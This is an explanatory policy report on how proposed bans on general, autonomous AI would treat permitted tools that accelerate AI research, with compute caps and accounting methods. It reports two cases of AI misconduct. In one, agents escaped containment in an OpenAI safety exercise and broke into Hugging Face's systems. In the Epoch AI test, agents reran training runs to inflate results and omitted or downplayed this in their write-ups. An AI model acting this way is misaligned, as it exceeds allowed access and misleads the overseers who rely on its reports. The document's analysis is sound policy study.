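# Permitted AI tools that help build prohibited general AI

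## What would a ban on autonomous, general and highly capable AI leave legal?

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would ban or tightly restrict the most powerful kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) and leave the rest legal. Their supporters generally want to keep systems that predict protein shapes or help programmers, and to stop systems that could do almost any intellectual work without a person in charge. Any such rule must distinguish the two groups, which also determines which AI tools engineers may keep using, including engineers who build AI.

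Nearly all these systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network scores well on some task. Running the finished network is called inference. Training and inference both use computation, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to distinguish prohibited AI from permitted AI. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. The AI to be avoided is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as "human-level AI". Aguirre finds that definition useless because humans differ enormously from one another and machines already beat all of them at some tasks. He proposes looking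 instead for systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, a combination called the "triad" here.

### The three properties

Aguirre defines a system as strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. A system also counts if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots qualify. GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, does not, and neither does a program that sorts images into categories.

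A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope of application, succeeds at tasks it was not specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, as does MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned a range of board and video games. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, does not qualify, and neither do self-driving vehicles or image generators.

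A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. If the system is general, it has to match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and MuZero meet this standard, as does o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4 and Apple's assistant Siri do not.

The bar for intelligence is thus expert level, well short of superhuman. The bar for autonomy is harder to locate because of the clause about what someone could easily make a system do. Programmers can wrap a language model in software, known as scaffolding, that lets it issue commands, see the results and continue. A model that only answers questions in the laboratory may become an agent, a system that acts on its own, once a customer writes such scaffolding. Whether the model was "passive" then depends on how much work the scaffolding took and how well the resulting agent performs.

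### Tiers, caps and liability

Aguirre sorts systems into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. Several tiers require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
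| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority over the developer | Safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below authorised levels, plus independent audits, with approval wherever people can use the model |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Prior approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to misuse |
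| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in running | No training until an international agreement lifts the cap | No deployment until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Under this scheme, a system with the triad needs prior approval, but it is prohibited outright only if it exceeds the two compute caps, the legal limits on computation in the last row. The more natural reading is that the caps apply to every model, including narrow ones, because Aguirre sets a hard limit on the computation behind any AI output in the essay's eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*. His wording for RT-4 ("any model that also exceeds" the limits) could instead mean that only a triad system can be classed as RT-4.

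Aguirre estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the training cap allows roughly fifty times as much. The running cap limits computation per second. A model like GPT-4 needs roughly 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to produce text as fast as a person thinks, so the cap would let it run at least ten thousand times faster than that. Models that reason at length need far more computation. Aguirre estimates that o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP per second, equal to the cap, to keep pace with competent humans on a set of abstract puzzles. Developers would have to report their totals starting at 10^25 FLOP for training or 10^18 FLOP per second for running. Both caps are adjustable, and Aguirre expects that better algorithms may force regulators to lower them. He considers a compute cap a crude tool. He thinks it can probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning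 AI far beyond human level, but is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to do serious damage unless it is set quite low. The proposal relies on the tiers and liability law to prevent such AGI.

Liability would come first, since legislators can clarify it faster than they can set up a regulator. Aguirre would treat creating and operating a triad system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. The developer would then face strict liability and pay for harm whether or not anyone was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so an injured party could recover the whole sum from any responsible firm. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could order a dangerous project to halt. Aguirre hopes that companies facing these liabilities will not build full AGI until they can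 make it trustworthy. He describes the whole package as a "prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence", but for AGI he expects the prohibition to result from cost and licensing.

"Ban" is shorthand for both Aguirre's scheme and stricter proposals that would forbid a class of system outright. A "prohibited system" is one that a given rule forbids anyone to build or run, and a "permitted tool" is one that the same rule allows because it lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and high capability.

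A developer escapes strict liability through a safe harbour, a condition that returns the developer to the ordinary law, under which a victim has to prove fault. Aguirre lists five:

- The system is small: its training and running stay below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP per second.
- The system is weak, performing below human experts at the tasks for which its makers intend it.
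- The system is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
- The system is passive: even after modest modification it can do very little without direct human involvement and control.
- The developer can guarantee that the system is safe, secure and controllable.

The first of these requires only credible estimates of computation, while the others require a safety case that an agency or an accredited auditor has approved. Aguirre's examples are a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but limited in ability, a self-driving car, and a highly capable general system that cannot act on its own. Once regulation arrives, systems that qualify for the safe harbours would be regulated more lightly.

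### Where particular systems would fall

Aguirre's examples place a few systems in the tiers. GPT-4 is strong only in generality and AlphaFold only in intelligence, so both belong in RT-1. MuZero has two of the properties, so it would be in RT-2 unless it also counted as autonomous. That is an odd result for a program that plays games, and it suggests that the tiers match risk only loosely.

A narrow optimiser for chip design is a network that arranges the blocks of a circuit to keep signal paths short and waste little power. It does only this task, and an engineer decides what to do with the layout it produces. If it matches expert designers, it is strong in intelligence but not in autonomy or generality, and RT-1 imposes no requirements on its developer before training. The requirements before deployment depend on "risk and use", which would allow a regulator to ask what the chips are for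 but would not require it.

A general coding agent of 2026, by contrast, has all three properties. The language model inside it has a broad scope, and o3 had already met Aguirre's standard of intelligence by early 2025. The agent's autonomy is hard to dispute after the summer of 2026. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to their assignment. According to the same report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its new model Astra might qualify as AGI. Such agents belong in RT-3, so their developers would need approval before training. Above 10^27 FLOP they would be in RT-4, and nobody could train them. An agent below 10^26 FLOP would remain in RT-3 but could still claim the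 safe harbour from strict liability, because the safe harbour depends on size rather than on the three properties.

Suppose the developer removes the agent's ability to run anything and sells an assistant that only proposes code, which a programmer reads, edits and executes. The assistant could still write code as well as the agent did, but it counts as passive if modest modification can't restore that ability to run things. It then drops to RT-2, where the developer registers the training run and must pass a safety case and audits before release.

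### Other proposals that define the forbidden thing by what it is

Aguirre's scheme mostly regulates the finished system, not how it was made. The training cap is a partial exception because it limits the computation used to make the system. Other prominent proposals take the same approach.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. A later Senate document, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes its central sentence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. The sentence names the product to be banned but does not mention the tools a developer might use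 to build it. The moratorium bill would instead restrict an input by stopping the construction of new AI data centres, whatever the builder means to run there.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the nearest thing to a statute. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Sanders's office has published the full text, which Stan links to in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). By Stan's account, the bill permanently bans systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined the first category more broadly. It covered any system that equals or surpasses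 people across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so, a clause close to Aguirre's test for autonomy.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its sponsors define as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. That threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's training cap, and GPT-4 exceeded it. The pause would cover large models whether or not they have the triad, though Casar has stressed that it would not cover all AI. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

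According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill bans not only superintelligence but also systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. In both accounts, the trigger is a trait of the system being examined. Unlike a model that rewrites itself, a tool that helps engineers rewrite a different model does not obviously have that trait. Aguirre draws a similar boundary when he suggests, in a note, forbidding systems that can autonomously improve themselves.

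The sponsors' summary lists penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses the same words. Neither document defines circumvention or mentions the use of lawful AI tools. A laboratory that used such tools to finish a superintelligent system would break the ban by building it. The documents leave unclear whether "circumvent" would also cover a company that supplies the tools, or one that prepares everything but stops short of the last training run.

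The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Critics have also called it too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, the bill would leave far fewer tools legal than its title suggests. General coding agents would be among the first tools banned, though the narrow optimiser would probably remain legal.

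### A permitted tool in the hands of an AI developer

Aguirre wants people to build "Tool AI" instead of AGI, and his examples include advanced coding assistants and AI-powered research tools. AI developers need these tools too. The chip optimiser in RT-1 can improve the processors on which someone later trains a triad system, and the passive assistant in RT-2 can write that system's training code. The assistant can also help find a compute multiplier, an improvement that gives the same capability for a fraction of the computation, and so bring a dangerous system under the cap.

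Aguirre writes that AI is contributing more and more to its own improvement, and that a runaway becomes likely once AI systems do AI research as well as human researchers. His method of counting computation, which he calls the compute causal graph, would count some of the AI work that went into a model toward that model's total. But his tiers, like the bans on superintelligence, depend mainly on each system's own properties, so a permitted tool can still help build a prohibited system.

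## How can a permitted tool help build a prohibited system?

A company building a prohibited system needs chips, code, data, a network design, a long training run and many experiments. AI tools can help with all of them. Some save people's time or the company's money, so the company finishes the system sooner. Others find compute multipliers, which weaken a compute cap.

### From the chip to the finished model

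Engineers who design a chip describe its circuits in code, arrange the blocks on the silicon and check that the result works. A narrow optimiser can do the arranging. The better chip performs more operations for the same money and electricity, but a model still needs as many operations as before, so the chip does nothing to bring a training run under a cap counted in FLOP. The gain also arrives late. Hardware improvements typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out, whereas a laboratory can put better software to work almost immediately. (Their co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

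AI tools can also speed up kernels, the short low-level programs that each tell a chip how to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two large grids of numbers. Training repeats these operations so often that a small time saving in each one adds up. A tool can write many versions of a kernel, time them and keep the fastest. This is easy to automate because a timer is enough to rank the versions. Like faster chips, faster kernels usually leave the number of operations unchanged.

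Better data, by contrast, can reduce the computation a model needs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a training budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, while improvements in model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The data improved because people collected more of the web and became better at extracting and filtering it. An AI filter that scores web pages for quality is very narrow, so a rule against the triad would permit it. However, the experiment measures the gain from better data, not how much of that gain came from AI tools.

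Language models can also write training material. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, developers already reduce their need for human-written text by letting a model attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed.

A network's architecture is how its layers connect and which parts process which input. Algorithms include the rule for adjusting the weights during training. Researchers have found many compute multipliers in these areas. One example is the "mixture of experts", a design that sends each piece of text through only part of the network. A tool can propose such a change, write the code, train a small model with it and compare the scores. It is much harder to know whether a gain in a small model will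 carry over to a large one.

The training run has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as a useful assistant. Large runs spread across many machines, some of which fail, and somebody has to notice and intervene. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as relying on rules of thumb and quick decisions, and notes that data on how well AI systems help is limited. A tool that catches a fault early saves weeks, but if the computation takes three months, the tool cannot make the run shorter than that.

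Researchers also have to choose which ideas to test, and good predictions help them avoid wasting scarce computation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A program that only ranks ideas takes no action in the world, so a rule that exempts passive systems would permit it, even though a laboratory could use its rankings to decide much of what to do next.

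### A measured gain from a narrow task

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an unusually clear example because its effect on training another AI system was measured. The program proposes changes to a piece of code, tests each one automatically, keeps the best and builds on them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that it sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's main language model, by an average of 23%. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which would be roughly a day in a three-month run. The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

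The saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it would hardly bring a prohibited system any sooner. A laboratory could collect many such savings, though, and a tool like this can keep searching for them at little cost.

It is also doubtful that AlphaEvolve is narrow. Each search has one fixed goal, and an automatic test scores the candidate programs, but general language models write them. A regulator could treat the whole system as an optimiser for code, or could look inside and find a general and capable model working through many steps without supervision, which is close to the triad. If the second view prevailed, the permitted tools would no longer include AlphaEvolve, one of the best-documented examples of a tool helping to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

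### What general agents contribute

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns general coding agents, which a rule against the triad might prohibit. The figures for these agents are much larger than AlphaEvolve's.

At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing the company's securities filing, reports that the share passed 90% that month. Code is only part of research, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of all the work AI performs. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with people supervising only at a high level, up from about 1% in March. The estimate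 calls for caution because it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help also rose quickly, from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网. The article adds that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining.

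If the law allowed only passive assistants, the share of code written by AI might stay fairly high, since an assistant can write nearly all the code in a project while a programmer reads and runs it. The 26% would be lost, because it counts work that the AI system led. AI still wrote only a tiny share of Anthropic's code in January 2025, a month before the company released its agent Claude Code, so autonomy may have caused much of the later increase. But the models also became far better over the same period, and nobody has separated the two effects.

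METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating whether its models were improving faster, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain it. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI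 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, and Anthropic may have just reached the same technique later. This is partly compatible with METR's account, which gives other factors the larger role in late 2025, so the two explanations differ mainly over 2026.

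### METR's analysis of pretraining loss

A second METR analysis uses the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

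*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

The curve shows the acceleration but not its cause. Coding agents may have contributed, since the break came while they were taking over much of the coding. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues for the ordinary explanation that OpenAI's stalled programme was catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, a model code-named Spud combined two years of research, and the company followed it with larger runs on computing power it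 already had.

OpenAI's own points fit that account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart. A ratio of seven therefore reflects the slow early period as well as the fast recent one. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small.

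Loss also leaves out half of the training because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Broader measures of capability show no matching break. METR has since hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output when they work on a problem, according to the Swedish site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

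The loss data are good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI sped up sharply in 2026, but weak evidence that AI tools caused the speedup. We also can't infer from them what a narrower or more passive tool would have achieved.

### Epoch AI's test of original research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested two agents on a complete piece of research. The agents had to invent a method for post-training, the stage after pretraining, that beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method from human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced this method.

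OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when the two methods were compared after similar amounts of elapsed time. A more generous comparison gives 35%, but it doesn't account for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from techniques it had already learned. The technique that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised did not improve performance.

Both agents also exaggerated their results. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both acknowledged in the transcripts that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out.

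Epoch gave the task to two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, and this helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra reached the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them.

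The test covers a single method, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Agents have done better on other tasks. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that agents found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, and that an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. They also note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

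Epoch's result is compatible with Anthropic's figures, because most research work is not invention. A laboratory can have AI write its code and even manage many experiments while people supply the ideas, and a permitted assistant would work the same way. Failure at solo research is therefore weak evidence about how much the assistant could help a researcher who already has a good idea. The exaggerated reports matter more, because someone has to check the work, which takes up some of the time the tool saves.

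### How much a partial speed-up is worth

A simple formula shows why the remaining human work matters so much. Suppose a project takes one unit of time. AI tools speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, and the rest goes on as before. The untouched part still takes 1 − f, the assisted part now takes f/s, and the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If tools make 90% of the work ten times faster, then f = 0.9 and s = 10. The project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its former time, so it goes about 5.3 times as fast. If the tools speed up only half of the work, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time and goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the assisted part took no time, the speed-up would be only 1/(1 − f), which is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second.

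The share of code that AI writes is not f, because programming takes only part of a researcher's time and the laboratory also waits for experiments and training runs. Anthropic's 26% is closer, although it omits the help that AI gives with work that people lead. If that 26% had taken no time and the tools had helped with nothing else, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast.

METR's estimate gives another comparison. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8. The example with f = 0.5 and s = 10 gives the same result, as does one with f = 0.6 and s = 4. The share of the work that the tools have taken over therefore can't be worked out from the overall speed-up alone.

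The formula treats the project as a fixed list of tasks that people complete one after another. In practice, when code becomes cheap, researchers write more of it and try ideas that they would once have dropped. That can raise the benefit above what the formula predicts. Other frictions lower it. Chan, Winter and colleagues list four:

- Each further advance tends to need more research than the last, and additional researchers duplicate one another's work.
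- Experiments need computation and training needs data, and both are limited.
- Some tasks resist automation.
- Some processes, such as long training runs, simply take time.

Chan, Winter and colleagues ask whether AI research could accelerate itself even as new advances become harder to make. The answer depends on r, the returns to research effort. Once AI systems do all the research, each improvement in AI also enlarges the automated workforce that produces the next one. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of new advances outweighs this effect and progress slows. If r equals 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They warn that the data are limited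 and the models highly simplified.

That calculation assumes full automation, or f = 1. A rule that allows only passive tools keeps people in the process, so f stays below 1 and the ceiling of 1/(1 − f) applies. For permitted tools, the formula therefore gives more reason to worry about earlier arrival than about a runaway. But a laboratory with passive tools could still build the first system that does the research alone. And if programmers approve whatever the assistant proposes without reading it, their share of the work shrinks towards zero and the ceiling rises.

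### Compute multipliers and the cap

A compute multiplier weakens a compute cap, whereas a faster project only reaches the same cap sooner. Suppose the law forbids training above 10^27 FLOP, and a laboratory uses its permitted tools to find a 4x multiplier. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP now matches one that used to need 4 × 10^27, so the laboratory can legally build a system that the cap would have ruled out before the discovery. To hold capability constant, the regulator has to divide the cap by the multiplier, which lowers it to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

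The same division applies to thresholds below the cap. Aguirre's safe harbour for small systems ends at 10^26 FLOP or lower. With a tenfold multiplier, a model as capable as one at today's cap could fall within the safe harbour and qualify for the ordinary liability rules.

Patel and Han's results give a rough sense of the speed. If their gains from data and from models multiply, the total from 2019 to 2025 is about 44-fold. To offset those gains, a regulator who had set a cap of 10^27 in 2019 would have had to halve it about every 13 months, reaching about 2.3 × 10^25 by 2025, close to Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4. AI tools did not produce all of the gains, and people would go on finding multipliers without them, but the tools may shorten that halving time.

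Nobody can work out the right adjustment from small experiments. Patel and Han's largest budget was a hundred-millionth of Aguirre's cap. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help small models little or not at all but become more valuable as training grows. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts is a 1.1x multiplier at 10^20 FLOP and a 4x multiplier at 10^25. A regulator who adjusted the cap based on a test at the smaller size would leave it more than three and a half times too high for the larger one. The developer would learn the true figure first, because it trains large models anyway.

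Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, which would avoid some of this problem. Loss measures what pretraining has achieved, so a multiplier that improves pretraining brings a model to the limit sooner, without anyone having to recalculate the limit. But pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think further post-training could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

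Larsen and colleagues also describe a problem with any limit that covers finished models but not the search for better algorithms. Companies still have a reason to look for improvements that they are not yet allowed to use, and permitted tools make the search cheaper. As the unused improvements accumulate, somebody may steal or leak them, which would help developers elsewhere. If a company later decides to break the limit, or regulators relax it, the company can apply all its unused improvements at once and very quickly make up much of the lost progress.

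## Does a ban on the finished system already reach the tools that built it?

A rule about finished systems can reach a tool indirectly, by adding the tool's computation to the system's total or by making the toolmaker pay for harm the system does. Aguirre's proposal includes both. It also lets regulators consider how people will use a narrow system, and one of its notes would forbid systems that improve themselves. These provisions work best against a large model that supplies another model's training data. They mostly miss small, specialised tools, including those that do far more than such a model to help build a prohibited system.

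### How the compute causal graph counts a tool

Aguirre defines a compute causal graph to add up the computation behind a model's output. For one output, such as an answer to a question, the graph contains every digital computation whose result, had it been different, could have changed that answer. This includes the run that produced the answer, the training run before it and the preparation of the training data. If another AI system wrote some of the data, the graph also contains the computation behind that system, including its training. It continues backwards through earlier systems and stops only where "a human has provided a significant change to the input". Under this definition, a developer counts an earlier computation unless there is a clear reason to believe it made no difference.

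Suppose a company trains a general but passive writing tool with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. It spends another 10^25 FLOP running the tool to generate text, and then trains a new model on that text with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Each training run is well below the cap of 10^27, but the new model's total is

6 × 10^26 + 0.1 × 10^26 + 5 × 10^26 = 1.11 × 10^27 FLOP,

which is over it. If a person significantly edits the text before training, the graph stops at the edit and only the last 5 × 10^26 counts.

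The tool's training compute counts in full toward the new model's total, however little the new model learned from the tool, so totals grow with each generation. If every model in a series takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and generates the data for its successor, the fourth model's total is at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and nobody may build it. The graph would therefore slow recursive self-improvement, the cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems, as long as people stayed out of the cycle, though Aguirre does not present it as a way to do this.

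Real regulators count only some of the computation behind a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward that total. A developer who trains on private AI-generated data must include the computation that generated it, even for discarded samples. If a tool writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The Commission excludes the computation used to train the "parent" model in distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. It also excludes the computation used to generate data that anyone can download, since developers may be unable to tell that data from other public data. The guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's *General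 FAQ*, but enforcement follows them, and fines became possible in August 2026.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a count closer to Aguirre's. They want developers to include everything they spend on the way to the final system, because a narrower count invites evasion. For example, DeepSeek-V3 learned in part from DeepSeek's stronger model R1, but the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1. Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that anyone can obtain for free, unless the developer released them itself shortly before starting work.

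*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives a narrower test. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. Text that other developers could reuse for their own models does not count. The four approaches give quite different totals for the same example.

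| Method | What counts | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, unedited text | The tool's training, the generation of text and the new model's training | 1.11 × 10^27 |
| Aguirre, significantly edited text | The new model's training | 5 × 10^26 |
| Casper and colleagues, if the company owns the tool | The tool's training, the generation of text and the new model's training | 1.11 × 10^27 |
| European Commission, private text | The generation of text and the new model's training | 5.1 × 10^26 |
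| Erben and colleagues, reusable text | The new model's training | 5 × 10^26 |

A cap of 10^27 would stop this model under two of the five counts. The European figures only identify models that need scrutiny, and all five totals are far above 10^25. If a legislature adopted Aguirre's cap but used the EU's counting rules, the tool would add almost nothing to the total.

### A small tool that finds a large saving

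Instead of the writing tool, the company could use a narrow optimiser, trained with 10^22 FLOP, to search for better training algorithms. Suppose the optimiser finds one with a 4x compute multiplier, and the company uses it to train its model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as before. The model now performs like one that used to need 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the cap, but its official total is 5.0001 × 10^26 FLOP.

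The optimiser adds 0.002% to the total, which is too little to notice under any method that allows for error, and the European Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. A more careful count wouldn't help, because the graph measures the computation that went into the tool, while the threat to the cap comes from the computation the tool saves. The writing tool pushed its model over the cap regardless of the quality of its text, whereas the optimiser barely changed the total even though it quadrupled the value of every operation.

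Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and writes that a limit on computation would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. He proposes lowering the limit, but that would happen only after an improvement had appeared. The tool used to find the improvement would stay legal, as would searching for the next improvement.

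Computation is also a poor measure of some larger contributions. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, notes that the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used AI models to generate whole training environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Such environments shape what a model learns, but the usual rules for counting computation capture them badly. Aguirre's definition includes them, since a different marking scheme would have produced a different model, but the total computation still doesn't measure how much they helped.

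### What would count as a significant human change?

The human cut-off can halve a total, as it does for the writing tool, so the meaning of "significant" matters a great deal, but Aguirre does not define it. If a coding assistant writes the training program for a new model and a programmer approves it without reading it, the assistant's own training counts toward the total, because the assistant's work clearly affected the new model and the programmer changed nothing.

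A programmer who reads every line carefully, finds no mistakes and approves the program has exercised real oversight but changed nothing, so on Aguirre's wording the assistant's computation counts in full toward the new model's total. If a careless colleague rewrites half the program, that computation may not count at all. This sounds perverse, but it is defensible if the total is only meant to indicate how capable the new model might be. Careful review makes a system less autonomous, which matters for its tier, but it doesn't reduce the computation that went into the system.

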